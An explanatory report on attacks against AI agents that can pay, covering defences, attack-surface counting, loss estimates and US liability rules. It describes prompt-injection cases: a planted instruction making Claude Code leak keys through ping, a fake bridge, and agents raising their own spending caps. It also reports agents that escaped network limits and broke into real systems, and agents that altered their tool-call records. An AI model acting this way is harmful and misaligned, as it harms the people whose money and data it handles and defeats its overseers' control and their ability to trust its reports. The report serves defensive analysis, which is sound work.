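Circle also emails a one-time code to confirm any change to the rules. This should stop a deceived agent from raising its own cap, unless it can read the mailbox that receives the code. Muse's filter for one-time passcodes addresses the same danger, which is why a way around the filter was worth $90,000 to Meta.

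### Treating the model as untrusted

Muse, Link and Circle all put some decisions beyond the model's control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), first posted in May by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that every agent should work this way. Operating systems already treat programs as untrusted and check what each one tries to do. The paper proposes treating the model the same way, with separate software that checks every action against fixed rules. It describes three mechanisms, none of which yet works fully for agents.

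**Separating instructions from data** would let an agent read a kettle's price on a shop's page without following any instructions there about what to buy. Language models lack this separation, and the researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past models trained to keep the two apart. Strict separation would also make agents less useful, because they often need to follow instructions they find, such as a guide to using a new service. Even then, false data on a page could still mislead the agent.

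**Least privilege** means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. An agent buying a kettle needs to browse shops and make one payment of up to $40, but not to see the user's health records. Developers can list a phone app's permissions in advance because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with every request, so something has to turn ordinary language into exact rules. Researchers can't yet prove that such rules match what the user meant. A second language model could write them, but an attacker might deceive that model too.

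**Information flow control** restricts where data can go after the agent has legitimately read it. Software labels each piece of data by its source and checks the labels before the agent sends anything. It could allow the agent to read a medical email and fill in a shop's order form, but stop it from copying the email into the form. But a language model mixes everything it reads. Once it has read the email, any sentence it writes could contain something from it, so the software has to treat the whole sentence as private. Before long, the software may block nearly everything the agent tries to send.

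The researchers applied these ideas to eleven real attacks and classified them all as failures to control the flow of information. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for permission before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer can be reached. A planted instruction made Claude Code use ping to send out secret keys. A list of safe actions is only reliable if its author knows everything each action can do.

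Muse relies heavily on least privilege, running in a closed-off cell with passwords hidden from it. Separate software called Sentinel checks each action. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, though, and if it uses a language model for some decisions, those will be less predictable than decisions made by fixed rules.

Some critics argue that a capable enough model will escape whatever software confines it. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents were doing internal tests with some safeguards turned off. The agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. Without any outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

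The researchers answer that the confinement was incomplete because the shared service could make internet requests that nobody had authorised. That explanation is fair here, but almost any escape could be explained the same way afterwards. It doesn't show that developers can find every such gap before a capable agent does, and the researchers acknowledge that complete confinement is difficult to build.

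### Twenty episodes and a fake bridge

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested how often planted instructions get past the model and what happens when they do. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model, Haiku, each attempted the same ten tasks as an agent operating a test cryptocurrency wallet, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained planted instructions, so 12 episodes included an attack.

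The models resisted in eight of those 12 episodes. For example, both ignored a false invoice. In two others, Haiku reported that it had tried to follow the instructions, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked it. In the remaining two, the models read documentation that recommended a fake version of a bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and both proposed depositing money in it.

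An allowlist refused the deposit, as did a more elaborate guard that Ghosh had built. The allowlist refused only because the bridge's address was not on it, and it would have refused a real bridge for the same reason. If an owner adds bridges to the list on the advice of the same documentation, the fake one will get through.

Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a success rate. The agents also knew they were using a test blockchain, which may have made them either more or less careful. Still, a better model might not prevent an attack like the fake bridge, because a deposit in a fake bridge looks the same as a deposit in a real one.

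Ghosh's guard holds the wallet's signing key, so the agent can propose a transaction but can't sign it. The guard simulates the transaction and checks the result against the owner's rules. It also attaches conditions that the wallet enforces when the transaction executes, such as a minimum amount the recipient must receive. These are needed because an attacker can change something after the check, such as by raising the fee on a token.

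Ghosh also compared the defences in 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Value taken by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71% | 83% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and rules | 58% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full guard | 94% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so we can't use these percentages to predict how well the guard would work against real attackers. The comparison between defences is more useful. In the 50 scenarios where the attacker acted between the check and the transaction, simulation missed all 50 attacks and the allowlist missed 40, while the full guard kept the attacker from gaining anything.

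Asking another language model to review transactions worked less well. On a smaller set of 60 harmful scenarios, a Claude model prevented 58%, compared with 93% for the full guard. The Claude model approved every deposit in the fake bridge. Showing it a simulation helped it catch fake exchanges, but also made it approve more transactions in which the attacker changed a contract after the simulation.

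### What the limits cost

An allowlist makes an agent less useful because it also blocks honest parties that are not on the list. In Ghosh's tests, it blocked 20 of 120 harmless transactions, and all 20 involved honest exchanges that had not been listed. An agent restricted to shops its owner already knows could not buy the kettle from an unfamiliar shop that sells it for less.

Low caps also block ordinary purchases. At Circle's default cap of 100 USDC a month, an agent could not make even one $200 purchase, the size reported for Muse. Ghosh's guard had a loss budget for each session. In three of five long test sessions, ordinary trading costs used up that budget, and the guard then refused legitimate transactions.

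Isolation can also make an agent look suspicious to shops. An agent like Muse shops from a browser in a data centre, and fraud systems often mistake it for a malicious bot and decline the order, according to The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents*. Sardine has a reason to emphasise this problem because it sells a solution. Hiding the user's device also removes evidence that a shop could use when a customer says the agent bought something without permission. The shop may therefore bear some of the cost of protecting the agent's owner.

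### Harm within the limits

An attacker who knows the limits can try to stay below them. In one group of Ghosh's scenarios, the agent made 20 to 30 trades through a dishonest exchange, losing about 1.8% on each, which was within the guard's limit of about 3% per trade. The guard's session budget of $5,000 eventually stopped the trading, but by then the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760 in nine of the ten scenarios. The budget resets with each session, so the attacker could steal more in the next one.

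Lower limits would reduce these losses but also stop more honest trades. Limits also can't detect whether the owner got what they paid for, as with the dishonest seller's $35 kettle. An allowlist helps only if that seller is not on it.

Spending limits don't protect private information either, and they wouldn't have prevented the leaks described in *Agents of Chaos*. Muse asks before it sends an email, but a user who approves a long reply may not notice one sentence copied from a private message.

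## How an added connection changes the risk

Each connection an owner adds to an agent gives attackers more paths to try, but it doesn't always increase the owner's expected loss. Some paths almost never work, others can cost the owner only a few dollars, and a new connection may replace a more dangerous one. But a connection can weaken the safeguards on another, and an agent may have connections that nobody meant to give it.

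### The cases compared

In this table, "observed" means the harm happened in real use, "demonstrated" means researchers caused it to show it could happen, and "possible" means the path exists but there is no confirmed case.

| Case | Who could reach the agent | What the agent could do | Could anyone undo it? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw installations | Strangers who got past the login, and authors of skills the owner installed | Use the owner's files, passwords and accounts | Partly: owners can change passwords but can't recall copied files | Demonstrated on a test copy |
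| Shapira and colleagues' test agents | Testers on Discord and by email | Run commands, release private email, delete files | Partly: an owner reinstalled the email software, but nobody can recall a leaked email | Demonstrated |
| Summer Yue's inbox | No outsider took part | Delete email | Not reported | Observed, as a mistake |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Anyone on X | Send tokens | No, though about 80% came back | Observed |
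| Lobstar Wilde | Anyone on X | Trade and send tokens | No | Observed, as a mistake |
| Agents on RentAHuman | Anyone with a worker profile | Hire and pay people | Money in escrow, yes; a finished job, no | Possible |
| Muse | Anyone whose web page or email it read | Shop, send email, use connected accounts | Some purchases, but not sent emails | Demonstrated |

The table leaves out the Binance theft and the 14 emptied Bankr wallets, because there is no good evidence that an agent made those payments.

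In both wallet cases in the table, a stranger's public post led an agent to send tokens immediately and irreversibly, without a person's approval. That combination probably matters more than the number of connections. Lobstar Wilde had little more than a social media account and a wallet. Muse can have many more connections, but the evidence of harm involving Muse comes from researchers.

Wallet losses are also easier to see than other losses. Anyone can look up a blockchain transfer, but an owner whose agent leaks an email may never find out. The table may therefore make messaging look safer than it is.

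### Counting the paths

A path pairs one entry point with one effect, so an agent with E entry points and A effects has at most E × A paths. The number may be lower because the software may isolate some entry points from some effects.

A new connection can add to this total in three ways:

- If it is only an entry point, it adds A paths, one to each existing effect.
- If it is only an effect, it adds E paths, one from each existing entry point.
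- If it is both, it adds E + A + 1 paths. The new total is (E + 1) × (A + 1), which equals E × A + E + A + 1. The final 1 is the path from the new connection back to itself, such as an incoming email that makes the agent send one.

Suppose the agent that shops for kettles can read web pages and email, and can send email. It has two entry points and one effect, which makes two paths. Adding a wallet, which counts here only as an effect, raises the total to four. Adding a hiring service, which is both an entry point and an effect, gives the agent three entry points and three effects, or nine paths.

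| Entry point | Sending email | Paying | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | From the start | Added with the wallet | Added with the hiring service |
| Incoming email | From the start | Added with the wallet | Added with the hiring service |
| Worker's profile or message | Added with the hiring service | Added with the hiring service | Added with the hiring service |

The wallet added two paths and the hiring service added five. Through two of those five, a line planted in a worker's profile could lead the agent to send an email or make a payment, even though the owner added the hiring service only to get errands done.

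If every connection gives an attacker both an entry point and a way to cause an effect, the number of possible paths from entry to effect grows with the square of the number of connections. Ten connections make up to 100 paths, and an eleventh adds up to 21 more.

The count depends on how finely someone divides the entry points, since a browser could count as one entry point or as one for each website it can open. It is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. It covers only attacks, not the agent's own mistakes, which need no entry point.

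### Does every connection widen the attack surface?

Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, warns in guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK that every component of an agent system "widens the attack surface". This is almost always right in the sense that each component adds possible paths for an attack.

*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) proves a similar claim for ordinary software. It defines a system's attack surface as the functions, channels and stored data that an attacker can use to send data in or get data out, and a potential attack as any sequence of steps in which data crosses the system's boundary. If a new version of a program keeps everything in the old attack surface and adds one function, every potential attack on the old version is still possible, and at least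 one new attack uses the added function. The larger attack surface therefore allows more potential attacks, as long as everything else stays the same.

Every connection probably adds at least one path. Even a calculator can add one if another company runs it, because that company or someone who breaks into its servers could return planted text instead of a number. By the same reasoning, the wallet in the example is also an entry point, because its supplier can put text in front of the agent. Counting it would give the final agent four entry points and twelve paths.

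But the proof does not show how likely an attack is or how much it would cost. Manadhata and colleagues also score each part of the attack surface by dividing the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort needed to use it. They point out that a system with 1,000 entry points scoring 1 each has a higher total than a system with a single entry point scoring 999, although most people would consider the first system safer. They therefore recommend their method only for comparing similar systems.

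### Why expected loss can fall

The expected loss from a path is the number of attempts times the share that succeed, times the average loss per success. Suppose an attacker tries a path once a year, and 2% of attempts succeed. If a success empties a $1,000 wallet, the owner loses an average of $20 a year. If the wallet holds $40, the average loss is 80 cents a year. An owner with twenty $40 wallets, each attacked once a year, would expect to lose $16 a year, which is less than the $20 expected from the single $1,000 wallet, even though there are twenty paths instead of one.

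**The chance of success** varies widely between paths. In the LivePI tests, the same models rarely obeyed planted emails but obeyed every attack in a group chat. Safeguards may not make a risky path safe. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

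The choice of model can also matter more than an extra connection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a newer model, in 129 browser scenarios. An owner who adds a connection and switches to a more resistant model at the same time could therefore face fewer successful attacks, even though attackers have more paths to try.

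However, attackers can choose which path to try. If eight paths are almost impossible to exploit and the ninth is easy, a sensible attacker will use the ninth, so an average success rate across all the paths would make the agent look safer than it is. Attackers also prefer some targets to others, so a wallet may attract more attempts than a calendar even if both are equally hard to attack. OpenAI, for example, says most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to get secret information out of a conversation and send it to someone else.

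**Isolation** can remove paths without removing connections. In the kettle example, the owner could have a separate program read web pages and pass the agent only the price, as a number. That would remove the three paths from web pages and leave six, although a false price could still mislead the agent.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested attacks on agents connected to several MCP servers. Each attack started at one server and tried to cause an action through another. These attacks work because the harness normally puts the output of every server into the same prompt.

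| What could pass between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only what the user approved | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Nothing | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Complete isolation stopped most of the attacks, but the agents failed at more than a third of their tasks, because useful work often means moving information between services. Asking the user first was a compromise, while telling the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation helped much less, reducing successful attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. The study used 2024 models, so the comparison between the settings is more informative than the rates themselves.

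**Replacing a broad connection with a narrow one** can make an agent safer even if it ends up with more connections. Browser control is the broadest common connection. Anthropic notes that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script could contain planted instructions, and that a browser agent can take many different actions once an attacker influences it. Suppose the kettle agent has a browser logged in to its owner's bank, mailbox and shops. Replacing the browser with two tools, one that reads product pages from a few shops and one that pays up to $40, would double the number of connections but greatly reduce the damage the agent could do.

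This works only if the owner removes the broad connection. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the user's access tokens. If the owner adds the dedicated tool but leaves the browser logged in, the agent has one more route to the same files. The proof by Manadhata and colleagues applies here because everything in the old attack surface is still there.

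### How one connection can weaken another

Adding a connection can also make existing paths more dangerous, because a safeguard usually relies on something the agent can't do. A spending cap protects a wallet only if the agent can't change the cap, and a confirmation step protects it only if the agent can't confirm its own requests. If a new connection lets the agent do either, that safeguard stops working even though nobody has changed it.

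*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with access to both an inbox and a wallet could raise their own spending limits, and nine of the ten models tested did so at least once. An owner who checked the inbox and the wallet separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

Security researchers call this a problem of composition, meaning that parts that are each secure may not be secure together. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the most novel kind of attack surface it identifies. The paper estimates that checking each tool call would add only 4 to 9 milliseconds, but it leaves open the harder task of proving that connections that are safe separately stay safe when an agent uses them together.

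An attacker who controls a minor tool can also gain the powers of the agent that uses it. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a fictional company whose purchasing agent has broad access to contracts, email and financial systems. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which the tool could never do by itself. The company's records show a trusted agent doing its usual job, so nobody notices for some time. A review that rated the tool as low-risk would have missed what the agent could do after reading the tool's output.

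Maloyan and Namiot tested how this risk grows with the number of connections. They put one MCP server under an attacker's control and varied how many servers the agent used in total. The attacker succeeded 47.8% of the time with only the hostile server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The rate at which attacks spread to the other servers' operations also rose, from 34.2% with two servers to 72.4% with five.

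The success rate rose more slowly than the number of paths. If each server had given the attacker an independent 47.8% chance of success, the rate with five servers would have been about 96%. The chances were probably not independent, because a model that ignores a planted instruction to send a message is also more likely to ignore one to delete a file. The fifth path therefore added some risk, but less than the first.

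The experiment does not show how likely an owner is to connect a hostile server. That chance rises with the number of servers, especially if the owner installs them without checking who wrote them. If 1% of servers were hostile and an owner picked them at random, the chance of connecting a hostile one would be 1% with one server and almost 5% with five. With five connected, a hostile server would also do more damage.

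### Connections nobody meant to grant

An owner who counts an agent's connections may miss some they don't know about. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had connected them to the internet, so a list of the intended connections would have omitted it.

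The earliest known incident happened in January 2026, but neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the mistakenly open connection until July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it knew to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, which it found in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

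No outsider attacked these agents, so counting attack paths would not have predicted the harm. The unplanned connection mattered because it let the agents reach real systems. It also made Anthropic's instructions false. The models often treated real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks they might have behaved differently if it had told them they had internet access. An incorrect list of connections can therefore mislead the agent as well as its owner.

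The connection was only part of the cause. Anthropic at first saw the incidents more as an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. A separate incident supports the later view. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In both sets of tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

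Ordinary owners can also give an agent more access than they realise. Examples include OpenClaw's default access to everything on a personal computer, the wallet that Bankr automatically created for Grok, and the connections that Muse can set up for itself. In the fictional purchasing case, the company reviewed the agent's permissions only when it installed it, so it missed later changes.

Anthropic believes it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs while the tests ran. Owners of ordinary agents can likewise test what an agent can actually reach, and repeat the test whenever they add a connection, instead of relying on the list in its settings.

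## What growth in deployment implies for future losses

Losses from attacks on agents will probably grow as more people give agents access to money, but nobody has enough data to predict how fast. Total losses would not rise if the number of agents grew tenfold but each attack became a tenth as likely to succeed. Even then, a flaw in a model or payment service that many agents share could cause very large losses in one year, and it is not yet legally settled who would pay for them.

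### Estimating the yearly loss

For all agents together, the expected loss from attacks in a year is:

agents in use × attacks reaching each agent × chance that an attack succeeds × average loss per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the only factor with much data, and those data come from tests. OpenAI measured a success rate of 0.21% per attempt against GPT-6 Astra, while the persistent attacker built by Kurakin and colleagues succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Kimi K3.

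Nobody knows how many agents are in use. Meta reported more than 10 million Muse accounts in October but did not say how many of those agents can pay for things. The number of attacks that reach a typical agent is also unknown. Estimates of the average loss rely on a few incidents that became public because they were large or strange.

The formula also leaves out agents' own mistakes, such as Lobstar Wilde's gift, which need a separate estimate.

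### Two illustrations with invented numbers

All the inputs in this table are invented. They show how the terms interact and are not a forecast.

| | Starting point | Illustration A: ten times more agents, same safeguards | Illustration B: ten times more agents, success rate one tenth as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Attacks per agent per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
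| Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Successful attacks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Average loss | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Total yearly loss | $2 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Yearly loss per agent | $2 | $2 | 20 cents |

In illustration A, each owner is as safe as before, but thieves take ten times as much in total. The total stays the same in illustration B, where each owner is ten times safer.

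A tenfold fall in the success rate is plausible for single attempts. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate fell about 18-fold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But better models don't stop thieves from stealing a wallet's keys or altering a tool call after the model has written it. Some owners will also keep running old software. If a tenth of the agents in illustration B kept the old success rate, the total loss would be $3.8 million, and more than half of it would come from those agents.

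### Forecasts of billions of agents

Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, has forecast billions of agents within five years. Circle issues USDC, the stablecoin used in almost all x402 payments, so it would profit if he were right.

The forecast of growth from 10 million agents to 2 billion in five years is not absurd. It would take one doubling about every eight months, and public agent tools have been doubling much faster than that. But the number of agents may not grow as fast as the number of tools. Most of those billions of agents could also be short-lived programs with a few cents each, in which case losses would grow much less than the number of agents.

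Forecasts of AI shopping rest partly on what people say they would do. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) cites a study by the consulting firm BCG in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI shop for them in at least one product category. Chargeflow sells merchants help with payment disputes, so it benefits if merchants expect more disputes. Actual use started small, with Visa reporting only hundreds of real agent purchases in controlled pilots in December 2025. Fortune (2026) still described adoption as relatively limited in April.

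Dave Gerry, who heads the security company Bugcrowd, predicts in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that agents will become the most common way for attackers to break in, mainly at companies, where he says most agents run. Bugcrowd would gain business from such attacks. If Gerry is right about the targets, the average loss could rise along with the number of attacks, because a company's agent can often reach more money and data than a shopper's.

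### Why averages mislead

Attackers pick their targets, and on a public blockchain anyone can look up a wallet's balance. Suppose 90% of wallets hold $10 and the other 10% hold $1,910, so the average is $200. Ten thousand successful attacks would steal about $2 million if the targets were random, but $19.1 million if attackers went after only the fuller wallets.

The same average can also result from many small losses or one disaster. If attacks on a million agents succeed or fail independently, the yearly total will stay close to $2 million. But the agents might share a flaw that attackers find in one year out of ten and use to take $200 from each of 100,000 agents. The average loss would still be $2 million a year, but it would come as $20 million in one year and nothing in the other nine. A company that had set aside $3 million could easily cover the losses in the first case but not in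 the second.

Many agents share components. A large proportion run on a few models, and in the public competition described earlier, attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on others too. Thousands of owners may install the same skill or send payments through the same company. Sharing also makes flaws easier to fix, since Meta can repair every copy of Muse at once. Whether one flaw causes a disaster therefore depends partly on who finds it first, attackers or defenders.

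### Thefts of a few cents

A thief could also steal a small amount from each of many agents. If a million agents each paid a dishonest service two cents a day for nothing useful, the service would collect $600,000 in a month. Each owner would lose 60 cents, which few people would notice and hardly anyone would report.

Checks that look at one payment at a time would probably miss this. Donald Kossmann, technology chief of the payment-dispute company Chargebacks911, says in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that someone who manipulates an agent's choice of supplier may produce a payment that looks fully authorized and within policy.

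A payment company that sees all the wallets has a better chance of noticing a million agents paying a service nobody had heard of. But linked wallets already make most x402 payments on the Base blockchain, so a sudden flood of identical payments may not stand out. The problem could also spread beyond cryptocurrency. According to the website ConductAtlas, Mastercard has launched a service that lets agents make payments of fractions of a cent.

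### What an attacker spends and gains

More agents can also mean more attacks on each one. Much of the work in an attack is finding a flaw and writing text that exploits it, and reusing that text on other agents takes very little effort.

In this invented example, an attack costs $50,000 to develop and 1 cent to send to each agent, and a success brings in $200.

| Agents within reach | Chance of success | Attacker's profit from one attempt on each |
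|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | loss of $31,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | $140,000 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | loss of $40,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | $50,000 |

The attack isn't worth developing when it can reach 100,000 agents, but becomes worthwhile when it can reach a million. Better safeguards then make it unprofitable again, until the number of agents grows another tenfold. Illustration B may therefore be too optimistic to assume that the number of attacks per agent stays constant.

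Spending caps, by contrast, can make attacks unprofitable however many agents there are. If the most a thief could take were $40, the average attempt at the lower success rate would bring in 0.4 cents and cost 1 cent.

Real thieves also keep less than they take. They may return part of it, as Grok's attacker did, or be left with tokens they can't sell at full price because there are too few buyers. Smaller gains deter attackers in the same way as a lower success rate.

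### Who pays now

If the agent that is shopping for a kettle ignores a $40 limit and spends $400, the outcome depends largely on how it paid.

| Payment in the US | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | Regulation E | The user, but lawyers disagree |
| Credit card | Regulation Z | The user or the merchant |
| Business payment order or wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
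| Cryptocurrency | Unclear | The wallet's owner, unless a company volunteers to pay |

**Debit cards and bank transfers.** Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days, but an agent's purchase may not count as unauthorized. The law firm Goodwin considers this question largely settled. According to its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a user who gives payment credentials to a person or an AI is responsible for the resulting payments, unless the bank has learned that the permission has ended or has broken its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) also concludes that consumers may be liable, but the association represents banks, which would otherwise have to pay. Lande, in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), warns instead that agents could dramatically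 increase what banks owe under the regulation.

Liability for an AI agent's overspending does not seem largely settled. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a consumer is liable when someone they gave a card to, such as a relative or co-worker, spends more than the consumer allowed. Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

An owner may have a better case for recovering money lost to an attack than money lost to an agent's mistake. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, treats certain transfers as unauthorized if a thief made them with login details obtained by theft or fraud. That should help an owner whose password was stolen from an agent's computer. It is less clear whether the same applies when a planted instruction makes the agent pay, because the thief never holds the password.

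Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, but it also lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to dispute a charge simply because they dislike the agent's choice, leaving the merchant with the loss. Large merchants may be able to pass that loss to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

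No US statute settles claims against an agent's provider, so courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and catch a connection. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Worldpay, a payment processor, also considers the division of liability among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms largely unresolved.

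OpenAI and Anthropic usually cap their liability at twelve months of fees, so a company that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, even if it had a strong claim and its agent lost $50,000.

### American Express and ChatGPT Wallet

In April, American Express announced the clearest promise to cover agents' mistakes. The terms in *The next generation of commerce* apply to US cards and to agents registered with the company. The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer approved, and the customer must first try to return the purchase.

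The $400 kettle would probably qualify, because its price exceeds the recorded limit. A poor kettle for $35 might not, because the terms allow American Express to reject claims about subjective requests such as "best". The terms would also do little against a dishonest seller who stayed within the customer's instructions.

It is unclear whether customers can claim yet. The personal finance publication Kiplinger describes American Express as currently the only card provider with this protection, but in its terms the company promised it "in the future" and left the list of registered agents for later.

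ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, is the first product to use American Express's agent system. It also works with Visa and Mastercard. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and total and approves them with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). This should prevent many mistaken purchases, but a user who approves the wrong item will find it hard to argue that the agent acted alone.

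OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. When it does, disputes about what the user meant are likely to become more common.

### Why companies and users may spend too little on safety

Suppose a safeguard would cost an agent's provider $5 million a year and prevent $8 million in losses. Society as a whole would benefit, but if users and merchants bear three-quarters of the losses, the provider saves only $2 million and has a financial reason not to buy the safeguard.

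Providers can also lose customers by adding safeguards. Goodwin notes that making users review a merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce risk more effectively but make the product less attractive. The Consumer Bankers Association says that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through new systems that lack the card networks' protections. The user would save a little on each purchase and discover that the protections were missing only after something went wrong.

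Users have a similar problem. If a stranger hijacks an agent and uses it to send fraudulent messages, the recipients may lose more than the agent's owner does. An owner who considers only their own losses will spend too little time on its permissions.

Concern for their reputation, however, gives companies a reason to prevent losses. Meta delayed Muse and paid researchers who found flaws, although nobody had established that Meta would have to repay users. This pressure is probably strongest on large companies with a well-known product and weakest on people who publish skills anonymously.

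### An insurance proposal from Carnegie Mellon

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have proposed a way for providers to compensate users automatically. It works as follows:

1. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as that its agent will never pay more than $40 at once. It deposits money in a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out under fixed rules.
2. The harness records every tool call. It sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, which would reveal any later change.
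3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a deposit.
4. An independent verifier checks the record. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user a fixed sum and returns the deposit. Otherwise the provider receives the deposit.

The provider also loses if it does not produce the record within three days. Users currently depend on records that the provider holds, and agents may tamper with those records. An investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

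The researchers tested the system on three sets of tasks. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness kept better records of things like the user's consent.

| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected with existing records | Detected with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with planted instructions | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench, customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
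| ClawsBench, office tasks | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 60% of the runs with violations. At least one promise in AgentDojo banned the specific phishing link the attacker used, a link that a real provider would not know beforehand. The customer service result is probably a better guide to everyday disputes, and it shows how much the records matter.

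False alarms would be expensive. With better records, the system reported a violation in 7.4% of the runs that had none. In one AgentDojo case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, and the system flagged the email as a violation because her address appeared only in his written request. If 1% of 10,000 sessions contained a real violation, the same rates would produce about 80 correct findings and 730 wrong ones. Most users would not file a claim over a harmless email, but some might if they knew the software would pay them.

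The proposal is also poorly suited to a flaw that many agents share. In the paper's example, a provider deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether per violation, so the deposit covers ten claims. If an attack hit 1,000 users at once, 990 of them would have to wait for someone to add money. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the reserve before its customers claimed.

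Ordinary insurance spreads such losses across many companies, and an insurer needs to know how likely the losses are. Hua and colleagues have not worked out how large the payouts or reserves should be. A fixed payout may also be much larger or smaller than the user's loss. Still, recording and checking a session costs less than a cent in blockchain fees, and the tamper-evident record would be useful in a dispute even without the automatic payment.

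### Which rules are binding

No law in force in the US, EU or UK is written specifically for purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow. General payment and consumer laws still apply. Most official and industry measures from 2026 are proposals, drafts or advice.

| Measure | What it covers | Binding in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's rules for agent platforms | Consent, identity checks, records and responsibility for agents' actions | Yes, by contract, for companies in Visa's network |
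| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes |
| Article 26 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers' control over agents that buy for them | No |
| UK Treasury consultation | Consent, checks and liability for agent payments | No |
| EMVCo's draft framework for card payments | A common way to interpret what the consumer authorized | No |
| Security guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies | How organisations should secure agents | No |

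Visa's October rules require agent platforms to verify the cardholder's identity and consent, set an expiry date for instructions and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. They also make the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's provider does. However, Chargeflow notes that the rules add no new procedure for disputes, and a card network's rules can't take away consumers' legal rights.

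The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. When someone first used a purchasing agent, its provider would have to ask whether they wanted to confirm every contract, only some contracts or none. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), even if the user chose none, the agent would have to disclose when a merchant had paid the provider for a recommendation and ask for confirmation. That would address one reason an agent might favour a seller even when nobody has attacked it.

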